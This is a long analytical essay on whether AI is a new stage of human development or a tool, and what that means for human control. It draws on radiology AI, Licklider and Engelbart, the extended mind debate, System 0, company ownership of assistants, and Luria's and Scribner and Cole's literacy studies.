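# Whether AI is a new stage of human development rather than a tool, and what that means for human control

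## What the claim says and what it opposes

Some philosophers, biologists and technologists hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) marks a new stage of human development because it is becoming part of how people think, pass on their culture and organise themselves. The more familiar view is that AI is a tool, which a person uses for a purpose they have chosen and can put down without losing the ability to choose purposes. The disagreement matters for human control because people control a tool by deciding what to do with it, and it is less obvious how anyone would control a part of their own thinking.

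In a hospital, an AI system could look at each X-ray as it arrives, move the urgent ones to the front of the queue, and draft a report with a proposed decision for a doctor to read, correct and approve. This example combines systems that exist. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* describes a trial in which eight radiologists read chest X-rays in two sessions four weeks apart, once unaided and in order of arrival, and once with an AI-ordered list and AI help in writing the reports. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, such systems flag bleeding inside the skull or a clot in the lung, and can also identify scans that are probably normal so that radiologists can review them faster or skip them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a research system called g-AMIE that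 also interviews the patient, then writes up the case and drafts a message giving a diagnosis and a plan. The patient doesn't receive the message until a doctor has reviewed it. Most hospitals probably don't use AI this extensively yet. In most of the uses that *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* reviews, the AI tidies terminology or fills in templates and leaves the conclusion to the radiologist.

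The AI is plainly a tool in one respect, since doctors can work without it, as the eight radiologists did for a session. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* likens checking a draft to a senior doctor checking a trainee's report, and we don't usually think a senior doctor loses her judgment by having trainees. But the doctor in the composite hospital approves only the drafts, not the order in which she sees her patients, and she cannot correct a report on a scan that never reaches her. A younger colleague who has never written a report from scratch might also find it harder to work without the system than she does.

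Two kinds of AI matter here. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it answer questions and draft documents. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, acting through software without a person directing each step. Agents are now often built around language models. Software that drafts the X-ray report need only be a language model that can also process images. If it went on to order the follow-up scan and book the patient in, it would be an agent.

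### Four claims

"More than a tool" can mean four different things, and people who use the phrase often mean all of them. These claims should be assessed separately because evidence for one may not support another.

1. The difference claim: AI differs in kind from earlier tools.
2. The integration claim: people and AI work as one thinking system.
3. The stage claim: this is a new stage of human development.
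4. The control claim: control of AI as an outside object must therefore fail, or must change.

Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, defends the difference claim by sorting technologies by how they stand between a person and the world. A dentist feels the tooth at the tip of her probe rather than the probe in her hand, and a practised crane operator attends to the hook and forgets the levers. Even a powered machine like the crane adds only force to what the person intends, and no logic of its own. Vacura argues that AI built on artificial neural networks, which learn from examples rather than simply following rules a programmer wrote, is different because it is partly autonomous, its workings are opaque to the user, and its outputs are unpredictable. A drafted X-ray report seems to fit this description, since the doctor reads it much as she would read a colleague's opinion and does not feel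 the lung through it.

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, opposes the historian Yuval Harari's remark that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on and correct its own conduct, and that present machines can't do these things. If that is right, it counts against Harari's remark but not against Vacura's point, because a thing can lack intentions and still be opaque and unpredictable. Margaryan also recommends that AI *should* stay under human control and serve human purposes, but one can agree with that and still doubt that it describes what happens in the hospital.

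Integration here means a lasting coupling in which a person or institution and an AI system think or decide something together and depend on each other to do it. The philosophers' thesis of the extended mind makes the bolder claim that things outside the head can be literal parts of a person's thinking. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that people and AI already form a unit of the coupled kind. They suggest measuring the coupling by mutual information, a statistic for how much knowing one series of decisions reduces uncertainty about another, or by how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions. In the hospital, that would mean measuring how well the draft predicts the signed report. Either measure would be misleading on its own, because a competent doctor and a competent program looking at the same broken rib will agree even if neither influences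 the other. We would also need to know what the doctor would have written without seeing the draft. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet directly validated their framework.

*The Evolutionary Framework for Human-Machine Alignment* (2024), a preprint without peer review, states the stage claim most plainly. It divides the history of life by how information travels, first through genes, then through learning within one animal's lifetime, then through culture. Each new channel makes up for a limit in the one before. Genes are too rigid for a changing environment, and most of what an animal learns dies with it. Culture carries explicit signs, mainly words, which a student needs years to turn into judgment. According to the preprint, language models lift this last limit because they hold the unspoken patterns of a culture in an external form that other people can draw on directly.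 It calls this fourth stage "machine culture transmission", but places humanity still in the cultural stage and treats the mind of the next stage as hypothetical. Its abstract also describes AI as a tool for reaching that stage, so a person can evidently hold the stage claim without the difference claim.

Gutoreva and colleagues are again the main source for the control claim. They write that safety "cannot be achieved by constraining an external system" and propose "co-regulation" instead, in which person and machine continually adjust to and limit one another. They have a serious argument for this. If the AI has already shaped what a person notices and which options look open, her oversight is partly a product of the thing she is overseeing. For example, a doctor who reads the AI's draft before the scan may look at the areas it mentions. But they also ask designers to build systems that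 show where information came from, indicate uncertainty, make sources easy to compare, and prompt people to check when the stakes are high. Each of these is a constraint that somebody places on the machine from outside, so the claim that control must change is much easier to defend than the claim that it must fail.

### What would count as a stage

A developmental stage here means a lasting reorganisation of human abilities that is general, hard to undo and passed on to the next generation. These four working criteria are this report's own, drawn from developmental and evolutionary theory, and none of the writers above proposes them as a set.

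Abilities are reorganised when people do a thing differently, not just faster. Vacura cites a 1976 experiment in which the psychologist Robert Siegler had children predict which way a loaded balance would tip. Between the ages of about four and ten, they moved through four levels of reasoning, each with more complex rules. But that is one task, and the criterion of generality requires a change across many. A change is difficult to undo if a person or a society cannot get the old arrangement back by switching something off. It is transmitted if the next generation acquires it through upbringing, schooling or institutions. The model for these last two criteria is the major transitions described in evolutionary theory, in which units that once reproduced separately became parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole.

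So far, the hospital example does poorly by this standard. Having radiologists edit reports instead of writing them reorganises only one task in one department, and those in the trial could work with or without the system. A trial with eight board-certified radiologists cannot show whether the change will pass to a new generation, because that depends on how trainees learn. A bolder statement appears in the summary of *How AI is rewiring the human brain*, which warns that as older generations die out, so may "the brains unshaped by algorithmic mediation". That would meet the criteria of irreversibility and transmission, but it is a conditional forecast.

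*The Evolutionary Framework for Human-Machine Alignment* proposes a different sign of a new stage, the decay of an older ability. Young children's picture-like memory tends to fade as they learn language, and by analogy, people's weaker recall of things they can look up might be an early sign of the next stage. This makes the stage claim too easy to confirm, because deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse, would count as evidence for it even if nothing more general had replaced that ability.

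### The three parts of control

Control over a process means being able to set its goals, see what it is doing, and change or stop it. A person can have much of one of these abilities and very little of another.

The doctor in the hospital sets the goal for her patient, but somebody else, perhaps the department or the software company, decided what "urgent" means. She sees the scan and the draft, but probably not why one scan is waiting behind another. She can rewrite any report, but very likely cannot turn off the ordering of the queue. With g-AMIE, a doctor has strong power to stop the AI, since no diagnosis or plan goes out before a doctor reviews it. She has less power to see what it did, because she works from a case summary of a conversation that the AI conducted. People often describe both arrangements as having a "human in the loop", which means that a person is present but doesn't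 specify which parts of control that person has. The phrase also leaves out the institution. A hospital that picks the software, audits it and can cancel the contract may hold powers that none of its doctors do.

### From Licklider to the present

The integration claim predates the technology it now describes. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) took his model from the fig tree, which needs an insect to pollinate it, and the insect, which needs the tree for food. He wanted people and computers to be coupled in the same way, and he distinguished this from two other arrangements. In a "mechanically extended man," the person supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine extends the person's arm or eye. In a "humanly extended machine," the system is nearly automatic, and people do the jobs that proved impractical to automate.

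His evidence was a record he tried to keep in 1957 of what he did in the hours he regarded as work. He found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. From this he drew a division of labour in which computers do the clerical work while people set the goals and judge the results. He states this without qualification in the article's summary, but later in the article he says that people will set the goals "at least in the early years".

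Margaryan reads Licklider as admitting that people might stay in the loop more to serve the machines than to be served by them. Licklider wrote something close to that about humanly extended machines, which he said were *not* symbiotic. The distinction is still useful, because a doctor who signs drafts mainly because the rules demand a signature is much closer to being part of a humanly extended machine than to being a symbiotic partner.

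Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart added the idea of a stage. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he treated a person, together with language, artifacts, methods and training, as a single system, and held that amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system. He imagined a writing machine with a stylus that could copy passages out of old drafts. If rearranging text takes almost no effort, people can write down disorderly thoughts first and sort them later. They can then handle more complicated thoughts, which makes new working methods worth having. One new ability can therefore force a redesign of the abilities above and below it. The criterion of reorganised abilities owes a good deal to this passage. Engelbart then listed three steps in the growth of human intellect: handling concepts, handling symbols in the head, and handling symbols outside it, for example with pencil and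 paper. The next would be automated handling of symbols by computer. To support this, he tied a pencil to a brick and asked how civilisation would have turned out if writing had always been that laborious, which is a good question but weak evidence for his claim.

Engelbart thus held the integration claim and the stage claim but did not infer the control claim from them. His system exists to develop a person's understanding and pursue that person's goals. He did not expect any change in biology, but Rheingold (1985) reports that he was trying to hasten what he believed would be the biggest step in cultural evolution since the printing press.

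Present-day versions tend to add the control claim, sometimes in a mild form. An article on the University of Cambridge's website, *Don’t worry about Generative AI. It’s just part of our cyborg-like future*, presents the work of the education researcher Steve Watson, who holds that people and AI are "co-evolving" and that "simply trying to control AI" misses this. He says users do something unexpected, developers adjust the program, and users adapt in turn. Developers are therefore responsible for half of this co-evolution, and although they are not the people using the system, they can set its goals and change it.

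Gutoreva and colleagues describe three stages in the relationship between people and machines, from AI as tool to AI as social agent to AI as part of the self. Vacura describes stages of technology, with neural-network AI as the fifth, and notes that they can exist side by side. Only a lasting reorganisation of what human beings can do would confirm that AI is a new stage of human development, and either scheme could be correct without one.

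### Integration and replacement

Licklider did not expect his symbiosis to last, and he was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study for the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. By his reckoning, that left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500."

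Integration is therefore different from replacement by a successor. In integration, the work depends on both the person and the machine and suffers if either leaves, whereas in replacement the machine carries on without the person and the work does not suffer. Both can happen in the same hospital on the same day. A doctor who reads some scans with an AI's help is part of a coupled process, but the AI has replaced her for the scans it sets aside without her reading them. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* cites evidence that systems that keep a human in the loop can cut the volume of reading by nearly 30 per cent without missing more disease.

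The current integration of people and AI is also weak evidence that AI won't replace people later. *The Evolutionary Framework for Human-Machine Alignment* points out that a partnership designed around what AI cannot yet do lasts only until AI can do it, and that some teams of people and AI already do no better than the AI alone. Some technologists answer this worry by proposing to merge people with AI through brain implants. But if machines did take over the thinking, the result would not be a stage of *human* development in the sense used here, because the abilities that had changed would no longer be human.

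Neither the integration claim nor the stage claim requires AI to be conscious. Gutoreva and colleagues define their coupled unit by what it does and leave open whether an AI system has intentions. Vacura reserves artificial consciousness for a speculative sixth stage that no present system has reached. The stage claim is about people's abilities. A hospital's doctors could lose the habit of reading scans unaided, and train their successors without it, whether or not the software experiences anything.

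## Philosophical arguments that AI is part of the mind using it

The idea that technology could be part of someone's mind owes most to *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which argues that some of a person's thinking, and even some of her beliefs, can lie outside her head. One of its examples is Otto, an imaginary man who relies on a notebook as his memory. The paper is not about AI assistants, so anyone who applies its argument to one has to show that the assistant does for its user what the notebook does for Otto.

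### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers start with Tetris, a computer game in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. She can rotate a shape in her head or press a button to rotate it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whose research they cite, calculated that mental rotation takes about 1000 milliseconds and using the button about 300, including the time needed to choose it. Players also used the button to check whether a shape would fit, not just to position it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that does the rotating. We would count the implant's work as part of her thinking, and the button does the same job, so we need a reason other than its location to treat it differently.

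Philosophers call the rule behind this step the parity principle. Under this rule, a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside the head. The process needn't be conscious, since much of what the brain does, such as retrieving a memory, isn't conscious either.

The argument about beliefs is bolder. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers reason roughly as follows:

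1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind, because most beliefs sit unused in memory.
2. Her stored information counts as a belief because of what it does. It is there when she needs it, and it guides her actions.
3. The entry in the notebook does the same for Otto.
4. The notebook's being outside his body cannot settle the matter, because whether location matters is the point in dispute.
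5. So Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, and part of his belief is on paper.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin whose brain is identical to Otto's but who once wrote in his notebook, by mistake, that the museum is on 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and they conclude that his belief differs from Otto's although nothing in his head is different.

Gertler, a philosopher who has reconstructed the argument, considers the part about beliefs more contentious. A critic can reject its first step by saying that only the thought now before a person's mind is truly a belief. Clark and Chalmers admit that this may be the most consistent reply. But it would mean that Inga doesn't believe the address either until she thinks of it, and that nobody believes very much at any moment.

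### Coupling and constitution

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can be closely coupled to a process without being part of it. People need light from the sun to see a tree, but the sun is not part of their eyesight. Adams and Aizawa make the same point with a joke in which a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician.

Clark replies that he never said the pencil thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, and he asks only whether something is a working part of a system that does. This is a fair answer in Otto's case, because the argument depends on what the notebook does for him, not merely on his being attached to it. It is less convincing for another test in the 1998 article, which is that removing the outside component makes the system less competent, just as removing part of the brain would. An author's books may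 get worse when she loses her editor, but that shows only that she depended on the editor.

Adams and Aizawa also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks on paper have meaning only because people have agreed on it. People often make a similar point about language models. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* argues that these models extend patterns of human understanding already present in language and lack the contact with the world that corrects human beliefs. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle whether AI can be part of its user's mind. The writing in Otto's notebook also gets its meaning from people's agreement, so anyone who counts the notebook as part of his mind already accepts that part of a mind can get its meaning this way.

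Embedded cognition is a less ambitious position. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (2018), extended mind theorists hold that some things in a person's surroundings are literally parts of her mind, and embedded cognition theorists reject this. The two sides can agree on everything an observer would see Otto do, so it is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between them. The integration claim requires only the embedded view, so a study showing that doctors and their software have become interdependent would support it without showing that the software is part of any doctor's mind.

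### The conditions applied to an AI assistant

Clark and Chalmers were cautious about extending their argument to cases other than Otto's. They listed the features that make his case clear, and said that the term "belief" fits less well when fewer of those features are present.

Otto's notebook is always available to him, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail on several counts unless a person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That describes many smartphone owners today. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys showing that 39.4 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, and that 31 per cent of adults said they interacted with AI several times a day. But using AI several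 times a day falls well short of rarely acting without it. A programmer who never writes code without an AI assistant might meet Otto's standard for programming but for nothing else. Occasional outages wouldn't disqualify her, since Inga's memory is also unavailable while Inga sleeps.

Otto can also get at the information easily. An assistant on a phone is at least as quick to consult as a notebook, but it is less clear what the user has access to. Otto finds "53rd Street" every time he opens the notebook, but a language model composes a new answer each time. Rewording the question can change that answer, so there may be no lasting entry that could be the user's belief. The notes that some assistants keep about a user between conversations are closer to Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers allowed that certain files on a person's own computer might qualify, and these notes are similar.

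Otto also automatically endorses what he finds in his notebook. Margondai and colleagues argue that an AI assistant fails this condition because language models tend to express 80 to 100 per cent confidence whether or not they are right. A sensible user therefore checks the answers, which makes a well-used model "consulted, not extended." The paper later gives a different reason, that generative AI fails the classical conditions because it is "too capable to be automatically endorsed." The first reason is better. A pocket calculator is far more capable at arithmetic than its owner, who accepts its answers without checking. People have reason to check a chatbot because it is sometimes wrong and gives little sign of when. Its capability matters indirectly, because a system that can attempt almost anything will be asked questions whose answers its user can't judge.

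This condition also has the odd consequence that a careless user might have an extended mind while a careful one does not. The condition concerns what people do, and many people accept AI answers without checking them, which Margondai and colleagues call the main way in which teams of people and AI go wrong. Clark and Chalmers could accept this consequence, since the twin's mistaken entry still counts as his belief. Extending a mind can make it worse, so showing that AI is part of someone's thinking would not show that this is good for her.

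Margondai and colleagues propose a category of "adaptive extension" to cover careful users, who trust the AI to the degree it deserves. They take the idea from Hernández-Orallo and Vold's work on "AI extenders," which adapt to their users and bring risks of dependency, manipulation and loss of the ability they extend. These are good reasons to study such systems, but trusting an AI to the degree it deserves doesn't by itself make it part of the user's mind. People also try to trust newspapers and accountants that way without those becoming part of their minds.

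Clark and Chalmers also note that Otto wrote the address down himself, having accepted it at the time, a feature that gets less attention. They call this condition "arguable," because people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. Without it, though, a person who trusts her assistant already believes everything it would tell her if she asked, including the populations of towns she has never heard of, which is difficult to accept. Keeping the condition avoids this result, but then most of what an assistant supplies doesn't count as the user's beliefs, because she has not seen it before.

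AI assistants therefore do badly as stores of belief, apart from their saved notes. They do better under the more modest claim about thinking as an activity. A writer who tries a sentence, sees three alternatives from an assistant, rejects two and alters the third is doing something like a Scrabble player who shuffles her tiles to find a word, and Clark and Chalmers regard that shuffling as part of her thought. Unlike the tiles, though, the assistant proposes words. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for processes that fall between creation that a person steers from within and processes that extend outside her. The word is awkward, but it allows for a paragraph that is only partly the writer's own.

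### Clark on generative AI, and System 0

Clark applied his view to the new systems in *Extending minds with generative AI*, a 2025 comment in *Nature Communications*. He argues that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains, bodies and whatever else was available, and that fears of mental decline go back at least to Plato's worries about writing. One of his examples is the board game Go, in which human players began to make more original moves after programs could beat the best of them. He also thinks people will need "extended cognitive hygiene", his term for good habits about what to trust and when.

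This suggests a reply to Margondai and colleagues. People learn where a calculator is reliable and then stop checking it, so they can endorse its answers automatically and still have good reason to trust them. The reply works for tasks that an AI system dependably gets right, such as fixing spelling, but not yet for open-ended questions, where a good answer on one topic is weak evidence that the next answer will be good.

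The "System 0" proposal treats AI as part of a person's thinking rather than as something she consults. Psychologists often follow Daniel Kahneman in dividing thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, analytical System 2. Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024), in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, add another psychological system, which emerges when people hand certain mental tasks to a network of data-driven AI tools. The zero indicates a layer beneath the other two, where software processes information before a person forms an intuition or an argument about it. One example is a recommendation system that decides what appears on someone's screen. Another would be hospital software that orders the queue of X-rays, because it affects what the doctor thinks about before she starts work on them. Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2025), in *System 0*, describe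 AI as a "cognitive extension" that comes before Systems 1 and 2.

The parity principle gives some support to the claim that a recommendation system is part of its user's mind. A person's visual system also selects what she will notice before she is aware of it, and we count that as part of her mind. But the recommendation system fails nearly all of Otto's conditions, because its user doesn't consult it, can't inspect what it left out and never endorsed its choices. Chiriatti and colleagues themselves say in their original account that System 0 shapes the inputs to a person's thinking "rather than simply extending them." A newspaper editor also shapes her readers' inputs, but she isn't part of their minds. System 0 is more convincing as a description of an influence that people rarely notice.

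There is little evidence for this idea. Gutoreva and colleagues, who rely on it, acknowledge that it still needs direct empirical validation. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger asks whether people who don't use ChatGPT are really so fundamentally different from those who do. His question is a problem for anyone who thinks AI has already produced a new stage of human development, but less of a problem for Clark and Chalmers, who hold that Otto and Inga differ only superficially.

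*Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) defends the theory against two competitors. One is "System 3," in which AI supplements or replaces a person's own intuition and deliberation. The other is "Thinkframes," AI-shaped environments that structure how whole populations come to know things. In all three, AI affects how people think, but a System 3 that replaced a person's deliberation would be closer to a substitute for part of her mind than an addition to it.

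### From part of the mind to part of the self

Clark and Chalmers had already extended their argument from the mind to the self. They reason that a person's standing beliefs are part of who she is and that some of Otto's are in his notebook, and they conclude that Otto himself is a combination of an organism and a book.

Gutoreva and colleagues think AI goes further than this. Their scheme has three steps, and they place the extended mind in the first, AI as a tool. The second, AI as a social agent, corresponds to distributed cognition, the idea that a group of people and their equipment can think as a unit. AI becomes part of the self only in the third. It is a little strange to class the extended mind under tools, since the theory holds that Otto's notebook is more than a tool. But they are right that a personalised assistant differs from the notebook, because it learns its user's preferences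 and ways of reasoning, and the user may then adopt what it generates as their own.

They support this with the work of the biologist Michael Levin, who describes a self as having a boundary set by the region in which it can take measurements and act. The boundary grows or shrinks depending on which systems the organism is coupled to. They also point to Spotify Wrapped, a summary of a listener's habits that people accept as knowledge about themselves. But accepting knowledge about yourself doesn't make its source part of you. A woman whose sister tells her that she always falls for unreliable men may accept this and see herself differently, but her sister doesn't become part of her. Levin's boundary seems too broad to support their argument, because it would also make a remotely operated submarine part of the pilot who measures and acts through it.

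Gutoreva and colleagues define the coupled unit by what it does, so they don't need to show that AI has intentions. A harder objection for them is that people and AI adapt to each other too unequally to coordinate properly. They reply, correctly, that people also work well together when their contributions are unequal. But those people are still separate, so the reply supports the second step in their scheme, AI as a partner, and does little to support the third.

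### An agent or a part of oneself

Two common reasons for denying that AI is a tool are that it acts on its own and that it has become part of us.

Martin Heidegger's essay *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) gives the classic description of the view that both reject. According to this view, which he calls instrumental, technology is a means to an end and a human activity. Heidegger thought this correct but incomplete, because technology also changes what people take things to be, so that a river becomes a supply of power. Technology changes people's roles too. In his example, a forester walks the same paths as his grandfather did, but the timber industry now determines his purpose there. This is a reason to doubt that people stand outside technology and direct it, but Heidegger did not say that machines make decisions.

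In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Harari argues that AI is an agent, unlike knives and bombs, which cannot decide whom to kill. Margaryan replies that a real agent needs forethought and intention, but this is partly a dispute about what "agent" means. In the weaker sense used here, an agent needs neither, and AI agents of this kind already exist.

Suppose the doctor's software no longer just drafts her report but orders the follow-up scan, books the patient in and writes to the family doctor overnight. It is now less like a tool, for Harari's reason, but also less like a part of the doctor, because she isn't consulting it, doesn't know what it has done until morning, and endorses its decisions afterwards if at all. Clark and Chalmers required a two-way interaction in which both sides shape what happens as it happens, and there is less of that here than when she was editing a draft. So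 as the software does more without her, one reason for denying that AI is a tool gets stronger and the other gets weaker, and a writer who uses both about the same system needs to explain how both apply.

Clark and Chalmers would not accept that being an agent prevents something from being part of another person's mind. They saw no reason in principle why someone's beliefs could not lie partly in a spouse, a secretary or a waiter who remembers what that person likes to eat. They say it depends on a high degree of trust, reliance and access. Much of what happens in a brain is also undirected, as when a forgotten name comes back an hour later.

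A process that acts on its own may run without supervision but still serve the person's ends, as her memory does, or it may pursue ends that are not hers. Only the pursuit of other ends is hard to reconcile with being part of her, and even the loyal waiter has purposes of his own that fall outside anyone else's mind. But running without supervision also weakens the case that an agent is part of her mind, because the longer it works between consultations, the less she contributes to the thinking.

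*Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) treats a person and an AI as two cognitive agents in one joint system led by the human, as when a driver and an onboard AI share the driving. This simpler account keeps their interdependence without claiming that either is part of the other, and it seems to describe most uses of AI agents more accurately.

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva and colleagues cite AI agents as a reason why ordinary supervision no longer works, since agents act over many steps and disrupt oversight before anyone can restore it. In their limitations section, they concede that claims developed mainly for conversational systems may not apply to agents. Their theory may therefore not apply to their best example of failing oversight.

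Research is moving towards agents. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort 1,223 papers on how people interact with AI. The share defending human judgment fell from 19.1 per cent in 2025 to 13.1 per cent in early 2026, while the share on making machines more autonomous doubled to 19.6 per cent. The 2026 figures cover only about ten weeks, and they measure what researchers write about rather than what users do. But if products follow the same trend, fewer of them will fit the claim that AI is part of its user's mind.

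### When a company owns the part

Otto owns his notebook, and the shop that sold it to him can't change the address written in it. But a commercial AI assistant runs on a company's computers, and the company can change how it answers or withdraw it. In *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026), participants in a discussion of System 0 worried that depending on such systems leaves people open to manipulation through developers' design choices.

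Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If an AI assistant is part of its user's mind, interfering with the assistant might be that serious. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* examines what their thesis would mean for a legal right against interference with the mind. Such a right would presumably protect Otto's notebook, and perhaps the notes saved in an AI assistant.

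OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether an AI is part of its user's mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that the retirement affected an estimated 800,000 users and caused a public backlash. Users said that something in the interaction had mattered to them, and critics treated this as a sign of unhealthy dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann object that institutions dismissed these accounts without good grounds, and they may well be right. But people also grieve when a friend moves away, so the sense of loss fits losing a companion at least as well as losing a part of oneself. Better evidence for an extended mind would be users who could no longer work through problems they used to manage with the old model, and who did not recover when they switched to another.

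Users may have a valid complaint about a change to an AI system even if the system is not part of their minds. Taking away a blind man's cane seriously wrongs him whether or not the cane is part of him. If a company encourages people to rely on a system and then changes it without warning, their reliance is enough to give them a grievance.

Ownership also affects the argument about control. The user of a commercial assistant sets the goal of a conversation, but the company chooses the model and its rules, and the user may not notice when either changes. She can stop using the assistant, but if it is part of her thinking, she loses some of her ability to think when she does. The company can still change or stop the system from outside. This kind of integration takes control from the user but leaves the company with much of its own, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that external control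 must fail. This does not settle whether mutual regulation could replace such control.

Microsoft reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Gutoreva and colleagues. It argues that because AI extends human intelligence, the people who build AI systems remain responsible for how those systems behave and should surround them with safeguards. Microsoft uses "extension" to mean that AI derives from human thought and language, not that an assistant is part of a particular user, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A company could be responsible for its model and also have obligations to the people who think with it.

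Those duties could conflict. A company that discovers its model is giving dangerous medical advice ought to change it quickly, even if thousands of people have built their working habits around it. A right to mental integrity could allow this but might require the company to give notice, let users export their saved notes, or keep the old version available for a time if it is safe. A user could avoid remote changes by running a model on her own computer, but then no company could withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

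## Whether earlier thinking tools created new stages of human development

People used tools to help them think before AI, so the claim that AI is a new stage of human development can draw on history. Writing is the strongest precedent, since many scholars have credited it with creating logic, science and abstract thought. The comparison supports the claim about AI only if writing reorganised human abilities in a general and lasting way. That would show that a thinking tool can produce a new stage of development, so AI might produce another.

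### Signs as tools for the mind

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934, explained how such a change could happen. He held that people use signs, such as words, numerals and tally marks, to manage their own minds, much as they use tools to manage things. Someone who ties a knot in her handkerchief to remind herself of an errand later sees the knot and works out what it was for, so she remembers partly by reasoning. Vygotsky thought that language changes a child's whole mind in this way. He said that young children think by remembering, and that by adolescence they use thinking to remember. In his view, signs change how mental functions work together rather than just strengthening one of them. Because children learn signs from their culture, people's thinking might be organised differently in different cultures.

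His colleague Alexander Luria had written in 1928 that tools change both their users and the users' surroundings, and he then looked for a place to test the idea. In *Cognitive Development* (1974), Luria asks whether a change in society only gives people new knowledge and habits or reorganises their mental processes. This question is very close to the first of the four criteria for a stage.

In 1931 and 1932 Luria led expeditions to villages in Uzbekistan and the mountains of Kirghizia, where the Soviet government was collectivising farms and opening schools. In *The Making of Mind*, he lists five groups of subjects. Two were illiterate: women in remote villages, and peasants who still farmed for themselves. The other three were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, collective-farm organisers who could often barely read, and women at a teacher-training school. He expected only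 these three groups to have changed how they thought. The researchers began with long conversations in tea houses or around campfires, then introduced their tasks as if they were riddles.

In the classification task, a person looked at drawings of four things and said which belonged together. Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of thirty, saw a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet. He wouldn't leave out the log, because tools are no use without wood. When the experimenter told him another man had picked just the three tools, he supposed the man had plenty of firewood. *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes* (Khan, 2014) reprints Luria's counts. Of 26 illiterate peasants, 21 grouped things by practical situation and one by category. Seven of the ten farm administrators grouped by category, as did all twelve young people with a year or two of schooling.

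Other tasks used syllogisms, in which two statements together imply a third. In one, the experimenter said that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. A 37-year-old villager answered that he had seen a black bear and never any other kind, and that he didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. In Khan's figures, nine of fifteen illiterate peasants solved syllogisms about familiar things without help, but only two solved those about unfamiliar things. When the experimenters told them to go by the words alone, all fifteen solved the familiar kind and six solved the unfamiliar kind.

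Luria concluded that schooling and new kinds of work had changed the structure of people's thinking within a few years. But the villager who had seen only a black bear was following a sensible rule about testimony. He said he could believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear, and he would not set that rule aside to answer a stranger's riddle. Luria acknowledged that illiterate people reasoned very well about matters that concerned them directly.

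Luria's summaries also make the results sound neater than they were. He writes that many uneducated people refused to sort coloured wool into groups. In the table that Khan reprints, two of the eleven housewives refused, and six sorted by basic colour, as most people in the other groups did. Spinuzzi (2023) adds that the psychologist Kurt Koffka, who went on the second expedition, disputed some of Luria's results.

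The biggest problem for the claim that writing created a new stage is that so much changed in these people's lives at once. Those who had learned to read had usually also been to school, taken on new work and attended meetings about production plans. The women training as kindergarten teachers had almost no instruction in reading, yet nearly all of them sorted the wool by basic colour. Something other than writing had probably changed how they approached such tasks.

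### A script that people learned without school

To separate the effects of writing from those of schooling, the American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied people among the Vai of Liberia who had learned to write without going to school. Spinuzzi (2018), in *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, notes that Scribner and Cole designed the study with Luria's expedition in mind and did the fieldwork between 1973 and 1978.

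The Vai had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier, and people usually learned it from a friend or relative. LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by Cole's laboratory, reports that about 20 per cent of the Vai could read this script. About 16 per cent knew at least a little Arabic, mostly for reading the Qur'an, and 6 per cent had learned to read English at school. The researchers could therefore compare people who had learned to write outside school, people who had been to school, and people who had done neither.

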